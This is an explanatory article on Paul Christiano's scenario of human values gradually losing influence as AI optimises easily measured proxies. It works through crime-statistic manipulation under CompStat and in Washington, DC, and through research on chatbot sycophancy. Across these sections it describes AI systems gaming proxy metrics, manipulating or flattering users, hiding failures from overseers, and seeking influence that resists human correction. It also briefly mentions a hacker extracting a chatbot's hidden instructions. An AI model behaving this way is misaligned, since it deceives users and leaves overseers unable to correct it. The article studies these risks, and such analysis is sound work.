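# Gradual erosion of human values through proxy measures, and whether it could amount to an existential catastrophe

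## The argument that easily measured goals could crowd out human values

Gradual value erosion is a scenario from the study of risks from artificial intelligence (AI) in which human values slowly lose their influence over the future. It happens without a war or a takeover, because institutions and machines keep getting better at pursuing things that are easy to measure. The best-known account is Part I of *What failure looks like*, which Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, published on the online forum LessWrong in March 2019. He called the outcome "going out with a whimper". Researchers disagree about whether such a gradual process could amount to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

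The scenario depends on proxy measures, which are easily measured stand-ins for goods that are hard to measure. Universities want valuable research, but a hiring committee cannot readily judge the value of everything a candidate has written, so it counts publications. The count is informative as long as researchers publish when they have something to report. Once their careers depend on the count, they have reason to split one finding over several papers and to avoid slow projects, and the count can rise without the research improving. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking the good it stands in for once it becomes a target. The damage is often tolerable. Sam Clarke, who discusses "publish or perish" in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020), points out that universities still produce much important work and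 that no clearly better system is available.

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano claims that the power to optimize for proxy measures will grow faster than people's ability to notice and repair the results. This goes further than Goodhart's law, which the post never mentions. In the comments, one reviewer regretted that omission.

### How the argument runs

Christiano gives the example of a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different pitches and keep the ones that work, or build a predictive model of Bob and search for the action most likely to win his vote. Both methods suit any goal whose success can be measured quickly and clearly. They are of little use for helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because there is no quick way to measure whether the help worked. That task requires understanding what one is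 doing and why it should turn out well. Data still help, but interpreting them requires the same understanding.

Christiano gives five pairs of goals that differ in this way:

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping that person figure out what is true |
| Reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty | Increasing that person's knowledge of the world |
| Improving reported life satisfaction | Helping someone live a good life |
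| Reducing reported crimes | Preventing crime |
| Increasing wealth on paper | Increasing effective control over resources |

Easily measured goals had an advantage long before computers, and Christiano argued that machine learning widens it. He used the term largely for techniques that try many things and do more of what works, or that consider many actions and take the one with the best predicted result. Such a system can search through far more strategies than any person could try, but only if its developer can score the outcomes, because the scores guide the search.

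Competition then spreads the effect. In a discussion under *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI* (2021), Christiano told the researcher Richard Ngo that firms, governments and individuals all pursue a mixture of goals, and that those pursuing measurable goals succeed more often and so come to control a growing share of resources. He expected the advantage of having an easily measured goal to grow, even if competition didn't become fiercer. Ngo objected that crude targets tend to fail in practice: a firm that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that maximises sustainable growth. Christiano answered that earning money, gaining users and surviving over the long term are easy to measure too. Ngo's point limits how crude a successful firm's proxies can be, but the firms that survive may still not be good for their customers.

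Institutions will try to harness the new power by giving AI systems proxies for what people care about, and Christiano expects each proxy to come apart from its underlying good under enough pressure. This is over-optimisation: pushing a proxy measure past the point where further gains in it reduce the underlying good. He gives four examples:

- Corporations deliver value to consumers as measured by profit, and end up making most of that profit by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft.
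- Investors own shares in these profitable corporations and try to use the proceeds to affect the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have had an effect.
- Police forces drive down complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints.
- Legislators pass laws that seem to address real problems, while the public loses the ability to perceive what the problems are.

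For a while, people can cope by noticing when a proxy has gone wrong and then replacing it with a better one or forbidding the worst abuses. Donald Hobson, commenting on the post, imagined an AI system that controls a city's traffic lights and is told to minimise jams. It sends drivers round in circles because moving cars do not count as a jam. This mistake is easy to spot and fix, and Hobson thought that many failures like it would teach people what to look out for.

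Christiano already answers this sort of optimism in the post. As the whole system grows more complicated, finding the right patch becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people hand that job to trial and error as well, and the search for repairs then has its own easily measured objective. He gave more detail in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI. AI systems, he argued, will have seen far more data about their own domains than any person has, will think quickly, and will be very numerous. Today the people who deploy an AI system often have to understand it quite well, but AI may take over that work too. In the last stage, millions of systems, each optimising something simple, together resist large attempts at reform.

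By then humans have largely lost their influence, and perhaps nobody can say when. The public has a vague sense that something is wrong, and populist movements push for reform without knowing what to reform. States that do slow the changes fall behind economically and militarily. Educated opinion stays divided because people really are getting richer for a time, and because the forces taking control from them look much like ordinary lobbying. Christiano told Ngo that humanity could benefit enormously from automated reasoning and still lose out, since his concern is humanity's relative influence. He expects human reasoning, which is now nearly the only thing that steers the future, to become one of several forces that do.

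Part II of the post describes a different danger, that training could accidentally produce AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. These systems would behave well as long as doing so benefited them, then cause a sudden breakdown from which people could not recover.

Christiano was describing what happens if people fail at intent alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. He did not think failure was the most likely result, and wrote in an exchange with the researcher Carl Shulman that his "median outcome" was that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also assumed that AI would be used fairly broadly across society, which he considered less likely the faster AI progresses. If progress were very fast, he thought the same basic problems would arise inside a single laboratory. When Tobias Baumann, another commenter,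 asked why advanced AI should favour measurable goals, Christiano agreed that it did not have to, but said this was what he thought most likely to go wrong in practice.

### Two meanings of value erosion

"Value erosion" can mean that human values lose influence over events, or that the values themselves change. In the first case, people want the same things as before, but their wishes no longer affect what happens. In the second, their wishes may still shape events, but they have come to want different things, perhaps things they would once have found repellent.

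Christiano mainly claims that human values would lose influence. The first part of his post ends with humanity spreading through the stars while its current values survive as one force among many, and not an especially strong one. In the comments, Wei Dai, whom Christiano credits with the example of persuasion and truth, proposed further scenarios. These included "memetic warfare" with AI-made ideas that leaves people effectively insane, and AI systems that lock in a distorted version of human values too early. Christiano classed both as different problems, not related to intent alignment as such. Wei Dai was not satisfied and replied that memetic warfare looked like an extreme case of getting what you measure.

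Wei Dai has a point, because manipulation is one of the main methods by which Christiano's optimisers succeed, and prolonged manipulation may change what people want. According to Clarke, once AI systems can shape people's values and their perception of the world, people become less likely to notice that anything has gone wrong, and so less likely to take back control. Changed values can in this way lead to lost influence. But values can also change without any loss of influence, as when a population keeps full control of its institutions and gradually comes to want only what those institutions measure. Evidence for one kind of erosion is therefore not necessarily evidence for the other.

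### What would make the outcome existential

AI systems do not exterminate anyone in Part I, so Clarke concludes that the scenario counts as an existential risk in its own right only if humanity gets stuck in a world much worse than the one it could have had. For that to happen, the drift away from what people value must be large, go uncorrected, and become permanent. If police statistics strayed far from the truth for five years until a new commissioner cleaned them up, the drift would be large but neither uncorrected nor permanent. Climate change might meet all three conditions without any AI.

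The post is less clear than it sounds about how large the drift would be. Clarke lists four readings. Humans might grow so weak relative to AI systems that they slowly die out, much as insect species do now. They might live on in addictive virtual worlds, free of disease and ageing but without real freedom or understanding. They might live better than people do today, while human values shape the use of perhaps one per cent of the reachable universe's resources. Or the proxies might improve enough over time to capture much of what people value, with some of the potential still lost. Clarke thinks Christiano had something like the third reading in mind, but does not see why it should be the most likely.

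On the third reading, an outcome could be an existential catastrophe even if everyone alive were better off than anyone is now, because the definition is based on lost potential rather than present misery. A reader who gives little weight to what humanity might have done with distant galaxies can therefore accept Christiano's whole argument and remain unalarmed. The drift might also be smaller than he feared. Jan Kulveit suggested in the comments that human values may be a combination of easily measured goals and a complicated picture of the world, in which case good proxies could represent most of what matters.

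Ngo objected most strongly to the second condition, that the drift goes uncorrected. In the 2021 discussion he distinguished the feedback used to train an AI system, which has to be cheap because training needs so much of it, from the feedback people use to judge a system in use, which can be slow and expensive and can therefore check many more things. A system trained only on cheap feedback has never learned to game the expensive kind, so people should be able to catch it misbehaving and replace it. Christiano thought the gap between the two would be small, because developers will look for any training method that does well on the expensive checks. He found it quite realistic to collect ten thousand historical examples of year-long plans to train on. He also argued that both kinds of feedback are similar, since each is a human judgement of how things look after some interval, and that both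 differ from what people really want, which nobody can define cleanly.

After this exchange, correction seems possible in some domains and doubtful in others. A bridge that cracks after three years gives people something to act on, even if its inspection reports were good. A population that wrongly feels well informed may never get a comparable signal. Other commenters expected AI to help with correction. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, somewhat expected the problem of Part I to be solved by default, because people would use AI to improve their own reasoning. Shulman thought that people with fairly well aligned AI would promptly use it to undo harms like click-maximising manipulation, and that people who had lost the power to do so would then lose nearly everything. On his view, the intermediate period of gradual erosion is unstable, and Christiano conceded that it might be brief.

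The original post gives the least support for the claim that the loss would be permanent. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano expanded on this claim by comparing AI systems to a hundred billion new employees to whom humanity has delegated its work. At some point people can no longer reverse the arrangement, because almost no one who does anything in the world, counting the AI systems, wants it reversed. Clarke proposed five mechanisms of lock-in, from short-term competition to active opposition by the AI systems. In a later remark, quoted by another commenter under the 2019 post, Christiano said he regarded the catastrophic versions of "you get what you measure" as a form of misaligned power-seeking, and power-seeking as the main way the problem becomes locked in. This is a substantial concession, because it means that proxy measures may explain how people lose control, but the loss becomes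 irreversible only with something closer to the scenario in Part II.

### Whether the process has begun

One objection, made in December 2019, is that a gradual process should produce early signs. Companies were by then using machine learning in a great many products, but the decade ended without any particular evidence that measurable goals were crowding out other goals. The history of computing seemed to support this objection. When new optimisation methods arrived in the 1940s and 1950s, people tried them on all kinds of problems and went back to common sense where the answers were absurd. They continued to care about love and justice even though no algorithm could handle them.

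One reply is that the scenario concerns a world in which AI does most of the economy's work, whereas in 2019 its economic effect was minor. Clarke reads the post the same way. Another reply is that the early algorithms gave recommendations, which a person could laugh at and ignore, whereas a learning system that acts on its own can do damage before anyone has looked at its output. There were also arguably some signs of the problem already, since biased classifiers were in use and nobody can measure a classifier's fairness directly. But when Clarke offered biased policing algorithms as an example, Shah asked in the comments whether people who weighed all the long-term effects would prefer more crime, higher costs and purely human bias. Shah did not know the answer, and the example proves little without one.

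The writer Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed with the objectors. Under the original post, he wondered whether Part I was a prediction or just a description of current events, and wrote that he saw little ability left in civilisation to achieve anything that a short feedback loop cannot measure. He offered no data for this impression. If he is right, the process is real but can start without AI, and people have lived with it so far. The appeal to scale explains why nobody saw the erosion in 2019, but if the signs are due only once machines run nearly everything, no earlier observation could count against the theory. The argument needs intermediate cases, in which strong optimisation of a proxy has already had time to do harm and people have had time to respond.

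### Why measurability, among all the weaknesses of machine learning

The other objection from 2019 is that, even if machine learning advances unevenly, it is unclear why the divide should fall between what is easy and what is hard to measure. Machine learning also needed huge data sets and was poor at learning cause and effect. A country's gross domestic product, for example, is easy to measure, but there are at most a few hundred historical data points, too few to train on. For any of these weaknesses, one can imagine AI advancing quickly everywhere else and leaving something valuable behind. The reply in defence of Christiano was that the other weaknesses would probably fade as the technology improved, while the difficulty with hard-to-measure goals was more likely to last because training needs a measured score of some kind.

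Evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the reply. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, concludes that AI's performance on programming tasks depends more on whether someone can check the result against a complete specification than on how difficult the task is. The review finds that current systems are strong and improving fast when there is a test suite to run, a crash to reproduce or a compiler to satisfy. The evidence is thinner for work without such a check, such as writing accurate documentation or judging how to restructure old code, and errors there are easy to miss because the work looks acceptable and takes a lot of work to audit.

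Training methods help to explain the pattern. In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts and a score strengthens the better ones. According to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), this method has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics, code and reasoning because a program can verify answers in those fields. Open-ended writing has no such verifier, and models optimised without one tend to write fluently but badly. The same paper describes an attempt to learn a reward from texts written by experts. If such methods work well, they will extend machine learning to more kinds of work, but by creating another proxy, resemblance to expert prose.

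Mathematics shows how quickly AI use can grow in a field where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *AI in math*, a tracking page from a research institute that measures AI progress, reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August, with 6 per cent crediting AI with a substantial research contribution. Some of that rise may reflect changes in how often researchers disclose AI use, and there is no comparable figure for a field where answers are hard to check.

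Other evidence suggests a broader advance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a finding by the organisation METR that the length of tasks AI systems can complete has doubled at broadly similar rates across nine benchmark domains. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* records rising scores in language, reasoning, coding and mathematics in 2025, and stronger results in tax, legal reasoning and corporate finance. But benchmarks only include tasks that somebody has found a way to score. Comparing them shows similar progress across many measurable domains, but not how well AI is doing at helping Bob decide how to vote.

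Comparing progress in coding with progress elsewhere is also difficult because laboratories choose where to work. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's series, notes that the series covers only coding tasks, on which laboratories concentrate disproportionately. Progress in coding may be quick because companies spend money on it, and checkability may be only one of their reasons for doing so. The same analysis observes that a composite index of many benchmarks also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024, so the acceleration was not limited to METR's tasks.

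What can be measured also changes over time. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested twelve models, released over three years, on one task, reproducing a piece of research. Scoring that allowed for partial success showed a steady trend where there had seemed to be a sudden new ability. The oldest models failed so badly that no test could have told one attempt from another, and anyone looking at the task then might have concluded that it could not be verified. Some of what people now call hard to measure may be work that AI still does too badly for anyone to have built a good test.

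The objection survives in a weaker form, because AI still does poorly on some tasks that are easy to score. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI describes a test in which models repeatedly play the same complicated board game. The results are easy to record, and as of July 2026 they showed little sign that the models learned from experience. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats novelty as a limit separate from checkability. In its theoretical model, the human effort H needed for a new, hard-to-check project grows with the project's size E as H ~ (ν + c)E, where ν is the novelty of the work and c is the effort of reviewing the output. Perfect automatic checking would remove c but leave νE, the effort of specifying what is wanted, because a check can show that an answer is wrong without showing what the right answer is.

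Measurability differs from the other weaknesses because when a model fails at something people lack the resources to check, the failure may go unnoticed while they rely on the result. If a model fails at a board game, the score shows it, and developers can work on the problem. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that verification remains limited by human attention and institutional capacity even as AI gets cheaper and more capable, and that using AI to check AI creates false confidence when both have the same blind spots. Developers can see when a shortage of data or a poor grasp of causation slows AI down, and they have strong commercial reasons to fix it, but they have much less reason to fix an error that no customer can detect.

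## Reported crime and actual crime

Police crime figures are a good test of Christiano's argument because police managers have worked hard to lower them for three decades, and outsiders have had time to examine the results. The goal is safety from crime, and the proxy is the number of crimes the police record. That number depends on what offenders do, whether victims come forward, and what officers write down. A police force can therefore lower the number by preventing crime or by changing the records.

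### How CompStat works

The New York Police Department introduced CompStat in 1994 under its commissioner, Bill Bratton. In *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability*, the political scientist Laurel Eckhouse (2020) describes how software maps recent crimes and senior officers question each precinct's commander about its latest figures at regular meetings, often combatively. Pressure passes from the mayor to the chief, then to the commanders, and then to the officers on the street. Departments also count arrests and citations, and officers have told researchers that low numbers could harm their careers. As *Measuring What Matters* notes, systems like CompStat have a huge influence on patrol assignments, performance evaluations and promotions, while police departments rarely track the harm done by unnecessary policing as carefully.

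A commander who needs a lower figure by the next meeting has several ways to get one without reducing crime:

- **Downgrading offences.** In New York in 2002, police under pressure to show weekly reductions recorded a string of sexual assaults in one neighbourhood as trespassing or other misdemeanours. The attacker grew bolder over two months, and nobody saw the pattern until he confessed and a detective went back through the precinct's complaints.
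- **Discouraging reports.** Officers can put victims off making a complaint, or simply fail to write it down.
- **Undervaluing losses.** Officers can record stolen property as worth less than it was.
- **Declaring complaints unfounded.** The police conclude that the reported crime never happened, and it drops out of the count.

Even homicide figures can be distorted. Eckhouse cites a magazine investigation that found Chicago police had classed suspicious deaths as "noncriminal death investigations". One was the death of a woman whose naked body lay in an abandoned warehouse, with evidence that someone had gagged her and tied her to a chair.

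### Why a conscientious officer might chase the figures

Eckhouse's model shows why the pressure can change the work of even those officers who want to serve the public. Officers in the model have three choices. They can shirk, for example by sleeping on duty. They can do guaranteed work, such as arresting people for carrying drugs, which reliably produces a number to report. Or they can take on long-term work, such as cultivating informants or investigating a criminal network, which the superior values more but which succeeds only with probability p. The superior checks on an officer with probability m and imposes a penalty z if the officer has no results to show. The superior cannot tell a stalled investigation from shirking, so both earn the same penalty.

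| Choice | Expected payoff to the officer |
|---|---|
| Shirking | y_s − mz |
| Guaranteed work | y_g |
| Long-term work | y_l − (1 − p)mz |

Here y_s, y_g and y_l are what shirking, guaranteed work and long-term work would be worth to the officer if nobody checked. More checking makes shirking less attractive, as intended, but it also makes long-term work less attractive, while the appeal of guaranteed work stays the same. An officer prefers long-term to guaranteed work only if y_l − y_g is greater than (1 − p)mz.

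In an invented example, the penalty is 10 and the chance of success is 30 per cent. A dedicated officer values long-term work at 5, minor arrests at 4 and shirking at 3. A lazy colleague differs only in valuing shirking at 6. With no checks, the dedicated officer does long-term work and the lazy one shirks. The dedicated officer switches to minor arrests once m passes one in seven, because 5 − 7m then drops below 4. The lazy officer keeps shirking until m reaches one in five. Any level of checking high enough to make the lazy officer work therefore also makes the dedicated one give up long-term work.

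Nobody in the model wants this result, and the superior would rather have the long-term work done too. Eckhouse treats falsifying a record as another kind of guaranteed work, since it reliably produces the wanted figure. Punishment usually comes long after the meeting where the figure mattered, and only if journalists or a government inquiry uncover the deception.

### What Eckhouse found in 47 cities

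Manipulated records are hard to study because researchers see only the altered version. Eckhouse got round this by looking at rape reports, which police can dismiss by declaring them unfounded. Police can do this with other crimes too, but many people wrongly believe that false reports of rape are especially common, which gives officers a ready excuse. Eckhouse combined the dates when large American cities adopted CompStat or something similar with FBI data on 47 police departments from 1990 to 2013. She then compared each city before and after adoption, allowing for changes that affected all cities in a given year.

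Eckhouse found that after a city adopted CompStat, the share of reported rapes that its police declared unfounded rose by about 1.9 percentage points, a 28 per cent increase on the average share of 6.8 per cent. If CompStat had merely improved record-keeping, the shares of murders and car thefts declared unfounded should have changed as well, but she found no meaningful change in either. Her comparison cannot exclude every innocent explanation, since some departments may have changed how they investigate rape at about the same time. But it is good evidence of manipulation, and it does not count manipulation through downgrading or discouraged complaints.

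Arrests for minor offences, such as drug possession, vandalism and disorderly conduct, rose by about 3,500 per city per year, or 12 per cent of the median. Including New York raises the estimate to over 20,000. Eckhouse writes of "at least" 3,500 arrests. This is the lower of her estimates, but its standard error is about 1,800, so the true increase could be close to zero or as high as 7,000.

She found no fall in serious crime. The estimated effect is close to zero, but its standard error is roughly 3,200 incidents per city per year, so a modest improvement is possible. The police recorded a larger share of serious crimes as solved, but more than half of the increase for rape came from declaring more reports unfounded.

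The result for serious crime fits Christiano's scenario less well than it first appears to. He expects the proxies to look excellent while the underlying goods decay. Eckhouse measures serious crime using police records, so her result means that the headline proxy itself did not improve. The average city got more minor arrests and somewhat worse records, while its published crime figures were about what they would have been anyway. Human officers under pressure were fairly weak optimisers. A more capable system might lower the figure more effectively, as Christiano fears, but the American data cannot show that it would.

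### Was New York's fall in crime real?

The argument over CompStat has been fiercest in New York, where recorded crime fell sharply. *City Journal*'s "Compstat and Its Enemies" credits the system with a 77 per cent drop. But when the criminologists John Eterno and Eli Silverman surveyed retired New York commanders, more than a hundred said that pressure to show reductions had led some of their colleagues to manipulate crime statistics. The commanders had been in a position to know, though some may hold grudges. A survey of this kind can show that manipulation happened, but not how many crimes it hid.

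In *The City That Became Safe*, the Berkeley criminologist Franklin Zimring compared the police count of homicides with the health department's death records, and the count of stolen cars with insurance claims. The independent records followed the police figures closely, so most of the fall in those two crimes must have been real. This doesn't contradict Eterno and Silverman, because homicide and car theft are among the hardest crimes to hide, and a department could report them accurately while understating assaults.

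Clarke makes a much more dramatic claim in his discussion of the whimper scenario. He writes that reported crime in New York fell 80 per cent in one year, while officers said in interviews that it fell only about 40 per cent. His only source is a podcast. The 80 per cent looks like the total fall over about two decades, and the 40 per cent is an impression rather than a count. The two figures also imply an implausible amount of concealment. If there were once 100 crimes, there would now be 60, but the records would show only 20, so the police would be hiding two crimes out of every three. Nothing in the death or insurance records suggests a gap of that size, and Clarke's figures should not be used as evidence of one.

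Clarke also thought it plausible that trying to improve the crime figures had made cities less safe than they would have been without CompStat. Eckhouse's estimates show harm to the people arrested and to victims whose complaints disappeared, with no measurable gain in safety, but they do not show that cities became more dangerous.

### Unrecorded crime in England and Wales

*Crime-recording: Making the Victim Count* (2014), a report by Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, compared the crimes that the public reported to police in England and Wales with those that police recorded. It estimated that police failed to record 19 per cent of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. The share was 33 per cent for violent offences and 26 per cent for sexual offences. Overwork and poor training also lead officers to leave crimes out, so not all of this was manipulation.

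The inspectorate kept checking, and by the early 2020s it estimated that forces were recording about 92 per cent of reported crime, so a large error had been substantially corrected. Recorded violence rose steeply during this period because the police were recording crimes they had previously missed. The national survey of victims showed no comparable increase. The correction made the police look worse while their records were improving, so a chief who is judged by the headline figure has little reason to start such a correction.

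### The inquiries in Washington, DC

A dispute in Washington, DC shows that much about crime statistics can remain unclear even after several investigations. In August 2025, President Trump took temporary control of the city's police, claiming that crime was getting worse and that the city had published fake figures. The federal prosecutor for Washington, a committee of the House of Representatives, the police department and the city's inspector general all investigated the statistics.

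*Leadership Breakdown* (2025), a report by Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee, drew on interviews with eight current and former district commanders. It accused the police chief, Pamela Smith, of caring more about the daily crime report, which covers nine serious offences, than about crime itself. One commander said a superior had changed their classification of a shooting in which nobody was hit from assault with a dangerous weapon, which counts towards the daily report, to endangerment with a firearm, which does not. Smith resigned in December 2025 and denied any manipulation.

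*House Oversight Democrats' Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks (2025)* uses the same eight interviews to argue the opposite. It quotes commanders who denied any pressure to downgrade crimes and described reclassification as a normal result of new evidence. The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. The commander who described the shooting spoke of "extreme" pressure over statistics but was also certain that crime really had fallen since 2023. Another agreed that the leadership wanted the lowest possible figure to show the mayor, but pointed out that a commander who hides crime will lose officers to other districts. This discourages manipulation, because the police also need the data to do their work. It is difficult to judge from excerpts how much manipulation it prevented, and the Republican staff had not released the full transcripts.

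The federal prosecutor's office found that police had misclassified a significant number of reports in ways that made crime look lower, according to *AP's DC’s inspector general is investigating police crime statistics (2026)*, but the office found no grounds for criminal charges. The Democratic staff cited a leaked draft of the office's findings that gave little support to the story about firearms. The draft identified only six wrongly classified cases of endangerment with a firearm, and none of the six should have counted as assault with a dangerous weapon.

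In July 2026, the inspector general reported a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" of the department's controls between 2015 and 2025, but did not find fraud or intent (*AP's Washington crime stats system experienced a ‘systemic breakdown’ of internal controls (2026)*). The department had dissolved its independent review unit in 2013, after which errors could pass through the approval process uncorrected. *FOX 5 DC's Decade-long breakdown in DC crime reporting revealed in inspector general report* adds that the system did not consistently log changes, so users could alter some police reports "invisibly". Without a record of who changed what, reviewers cannot later tell an honest correction from a deliberate manipulation.

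The department put thirteen officers on leave as a result of its internal investigation, Lybrand reported in May (*13 DC police officers placed on leave following probe*, 2026), but the interim chief declined to say what the investigators had found. A lawyer for one captain told Gathright and Davies that the department was accusing some managers who had only corrected mistakes (*Multiple D.C. police leaders face firing, some tied to crime stats probe*). By late July, eleven of the thirteen were still on leave and two had left the force.

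These inquiries established that the records were unreliable for a decade and that some of the errors made the police look better. They did not establish how many crimes the figures missed, or that the fall in crime was not real. Whether the chief ordered any manipulation remains disputed on the public evidence. The police counted 127 homicides in 2025, 32 per cent fewer than the year before, and the Democratic staff pointed to emergency-room admissions and gunshot sensors as further evidence of a decline. *NOTUS's Inspection Finds ‘Systemic Breakdown’ in D.C Police’s Crime Reporting* reports that officers and close observers generally do not doubt that the city has become much safer since 2023.

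### Why outsiders could find the gap

Outsiders could check the police because other people had their own reasons to keep records. Doctors certify deaths whether or not a precinct has met its target. Insurers pay for stolen cars, so they want to know how many there are. Researchers who run victim surveys ask people what has happened to them, including crimes they never reported. In August 2025, a Washington police supervisor mistook three emergency calls about separate burglaries for calls about the same event. The error came to light only because the city's emergency-call agency, which had its own record of the calls, asked for clarification.

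Whistleblowers have provided information that the records leave out. One New York officer taped meetings at which superiors gave patrol officers quotas for arrests and citations. In Washington, the House committee began its investigation after whistleblower disclosures. Shortly before that, the department had settled a case over allegations that senior officials had falsified crime statistics.

However, these checks are often weakest for the offences that are easiest to hide from the count. Deaths and stolen cars leave records outside the police, but a threat or a rape may leave none unless somebody asks the victim. A national survey rarely reaches enough people in a single precinct to test its commander's figures, and local surveys are scarce. Malcolm Sparrow (2015), in *Measuring Performance in a Modern Police Organization*, noted that a few departments regularly surveyed citizens about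 their satisfaction but most did not.

A measure can also lose its independence. Eckhouse warns that any measure becomes vulnerable to manipulation once it is a core part of how superiors judge performance. If a city began to promote commanders for good results in a victim survey, the commanders would have a reason to influence what victims say. The police in Christiano's hypothetical already influence how secure the public reports feeling, as well as complaints.

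### Would people notice an AI doing the same?

Donald Hobson, who gave the traffic-light example in the comments on *What failure looks like*, also imagined an AI system given the task of reducing crime, which discovers that longer report forms lead to fewer reports. He thought people would quickly realise what it was doing and forbid it. The system would have to fail and be patched many times before it found a method that nobody noticed, and each failure would make people slower to trust such systems. Hobson therefore expected AI of this kind to be about as well aligned with human interests as modern capitalism, and not much more powerful.

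Hobson is probably right that people would quickly notice the form, because everyone who reports a crime has to fill it in. The methods police actually used were harder to see, because they altered one report at a time and each change could pass for an ordinary judgement about evidence. In New York, officers concealed a series of sexual assaults for two months just by mislabelling them, and Washington's controls failed for ten years. "Quickly" is therefore too optimistic even for human manipulators. Hobson's account of the patches also raises a problem he doesn't address. If people only forbid the tricks they notice, a system that learns by trial and error will keep the ones they miss.

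Clarke thought AI would make detection harder. He argued that those who tampered with CompStat eventually got caught because people can understand most human institutions at least partly, whereas machine-learning systems are difficult to interpret. Rohin Shah replied that such systems are easier to inspect than human beings, so replacing one officer with one AI system should not make much difference. He granted that a single system in place of a whole institution would probably be harder to understand. Another commenter, Ofer, objected that even a single replacement matters, because we can ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page, and check with colleagues, but we cannot do this with the algorithm that selects posts for Facebook. Clarke accepted that Christiano's scenario was closer to replacing individuals, but worried that competition would favour new kinds of institution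 that people understand less well.

The police cases suggest that this argument puts too much weight on interpretability. Zimring compared police figures with records that the police did not control. The British inspectors took reports from the forces' own logs of calls and incidents and checked whether officers had recorded them as crimes. Neither method required knowing what any officer was thinking, so both would work on an AI system whose reasoning nobody understood, although the second would need a log of incoming reports that the system could not alter. An AI system might be easier to audit than Washington's police if its operators kept a log of every change.

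Clarke gives an example that would not show up in such a log. An AI police service with the goal of minimising complaints by the end of the day might offer better protection to people who do not complain. It would not falsify any record, and the people it protected would have no reason to object. A survey of residents about crime and their dealings with the police could still reveal the pattern, if someone outside the system ran it and residents felt free to answer honestly.

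Insiders are harder to replace. Much of what the public knows about CompStat's abuses comes from officers who objected to them, and a department that used software to record and classify crimes would have fewer people who could object. Clarke's fear is most plausible in such a department, for crimes that leave no record outside the police system. For homicide and car theft, Hobson's confidence looks justified as long as doctors and insurers keep their own counts.

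## Feeling certain and knowing more

Zimring could check New York's murder figures because doctors certify deaths for purposes other than counting crime. Nobody keeps a comparable record of how well people understand the world, so a mistaken belief can survive much longer than a false crime count. Two of Christiano's pairs concern this kind of mistake. It is easier to make someone feel less uncertain than to increase their knowledge, and easier to persuade them than to help them find out what is true. When he wrote this in 2019, there was little to test it on. Hundreds of millions of people now ask chatbots questions, and researchers have begun to measure how the answers affect them.

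Much of this research concerns sycophancy, an AI system's telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

### What a thumbs-up measures

A company that runs a chatbot can put a thumbs-up button under every answer. Users press it within seconds, whether they asked about tax law or a divorce, and collecting the ratings costs the company almost nothing. Confidence and persuasion are nearly as easy to measure, because nobody has to know the right answer. A researcher asks people how sure they are, or how far they agree with a statement, before and after a conversation, and subtracts the first number from the second.

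Measuring accuracy requires a right answer. For settled factual questions this takes little work, because someone can write an answer key once and a program can apply it to every later model. Questions without a key are harder. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong". A chatbot that answers "You did what's right for you" is flattering the user, but a simple test for agreement would miss this because the answer contradicts what the user said. They call this social sycophancy, and there is very little to check such answers against.

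Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they expected of AI. They then tested whether people reward it. They compared the unmodified GPT-5.4-mini with three versions made using different instructions: an "objective" one that put accuracy ahead of agreement, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one. When a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers to factual questions, the objective version was accurate 81.9 per cent of the time, the unmodified model 59.6 per cent and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7 per cent.

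Two hundred people then discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the four versions. Another 198 got feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and less trustworthy than the unmodified model. A company that chose between these versions by user ratings would reject the objective one, even though it was the most accurate.

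However, the two sycophantic versions got no better ratings than the unmodified model. With only about fifty people per version in each experiment, a small difference could easily have been missed. But approval may also level off once a model is agreeable enough, in which case training on approval would not make it more so. The differences between versions also did no visible harm here. The final emails were about equally good, and people changed their opinions about equally often. Those who had talked to the objective version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinion than those who had talked to the unmodified model. That is an improvement only if they had been too confident before, which is hard to judge because there is no agreed right answer about the four-day week.

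### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported widespread complaints that it supported delusions.

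OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

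OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account describes no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs signal. Another possible cause is a change in the model's hidden instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted these instructions before and after the update was withdrawn, and found changes that could explain the flattery. The episode is therefore consistent with the theory that training on approval produces sycophancy, but doesn't prove it.

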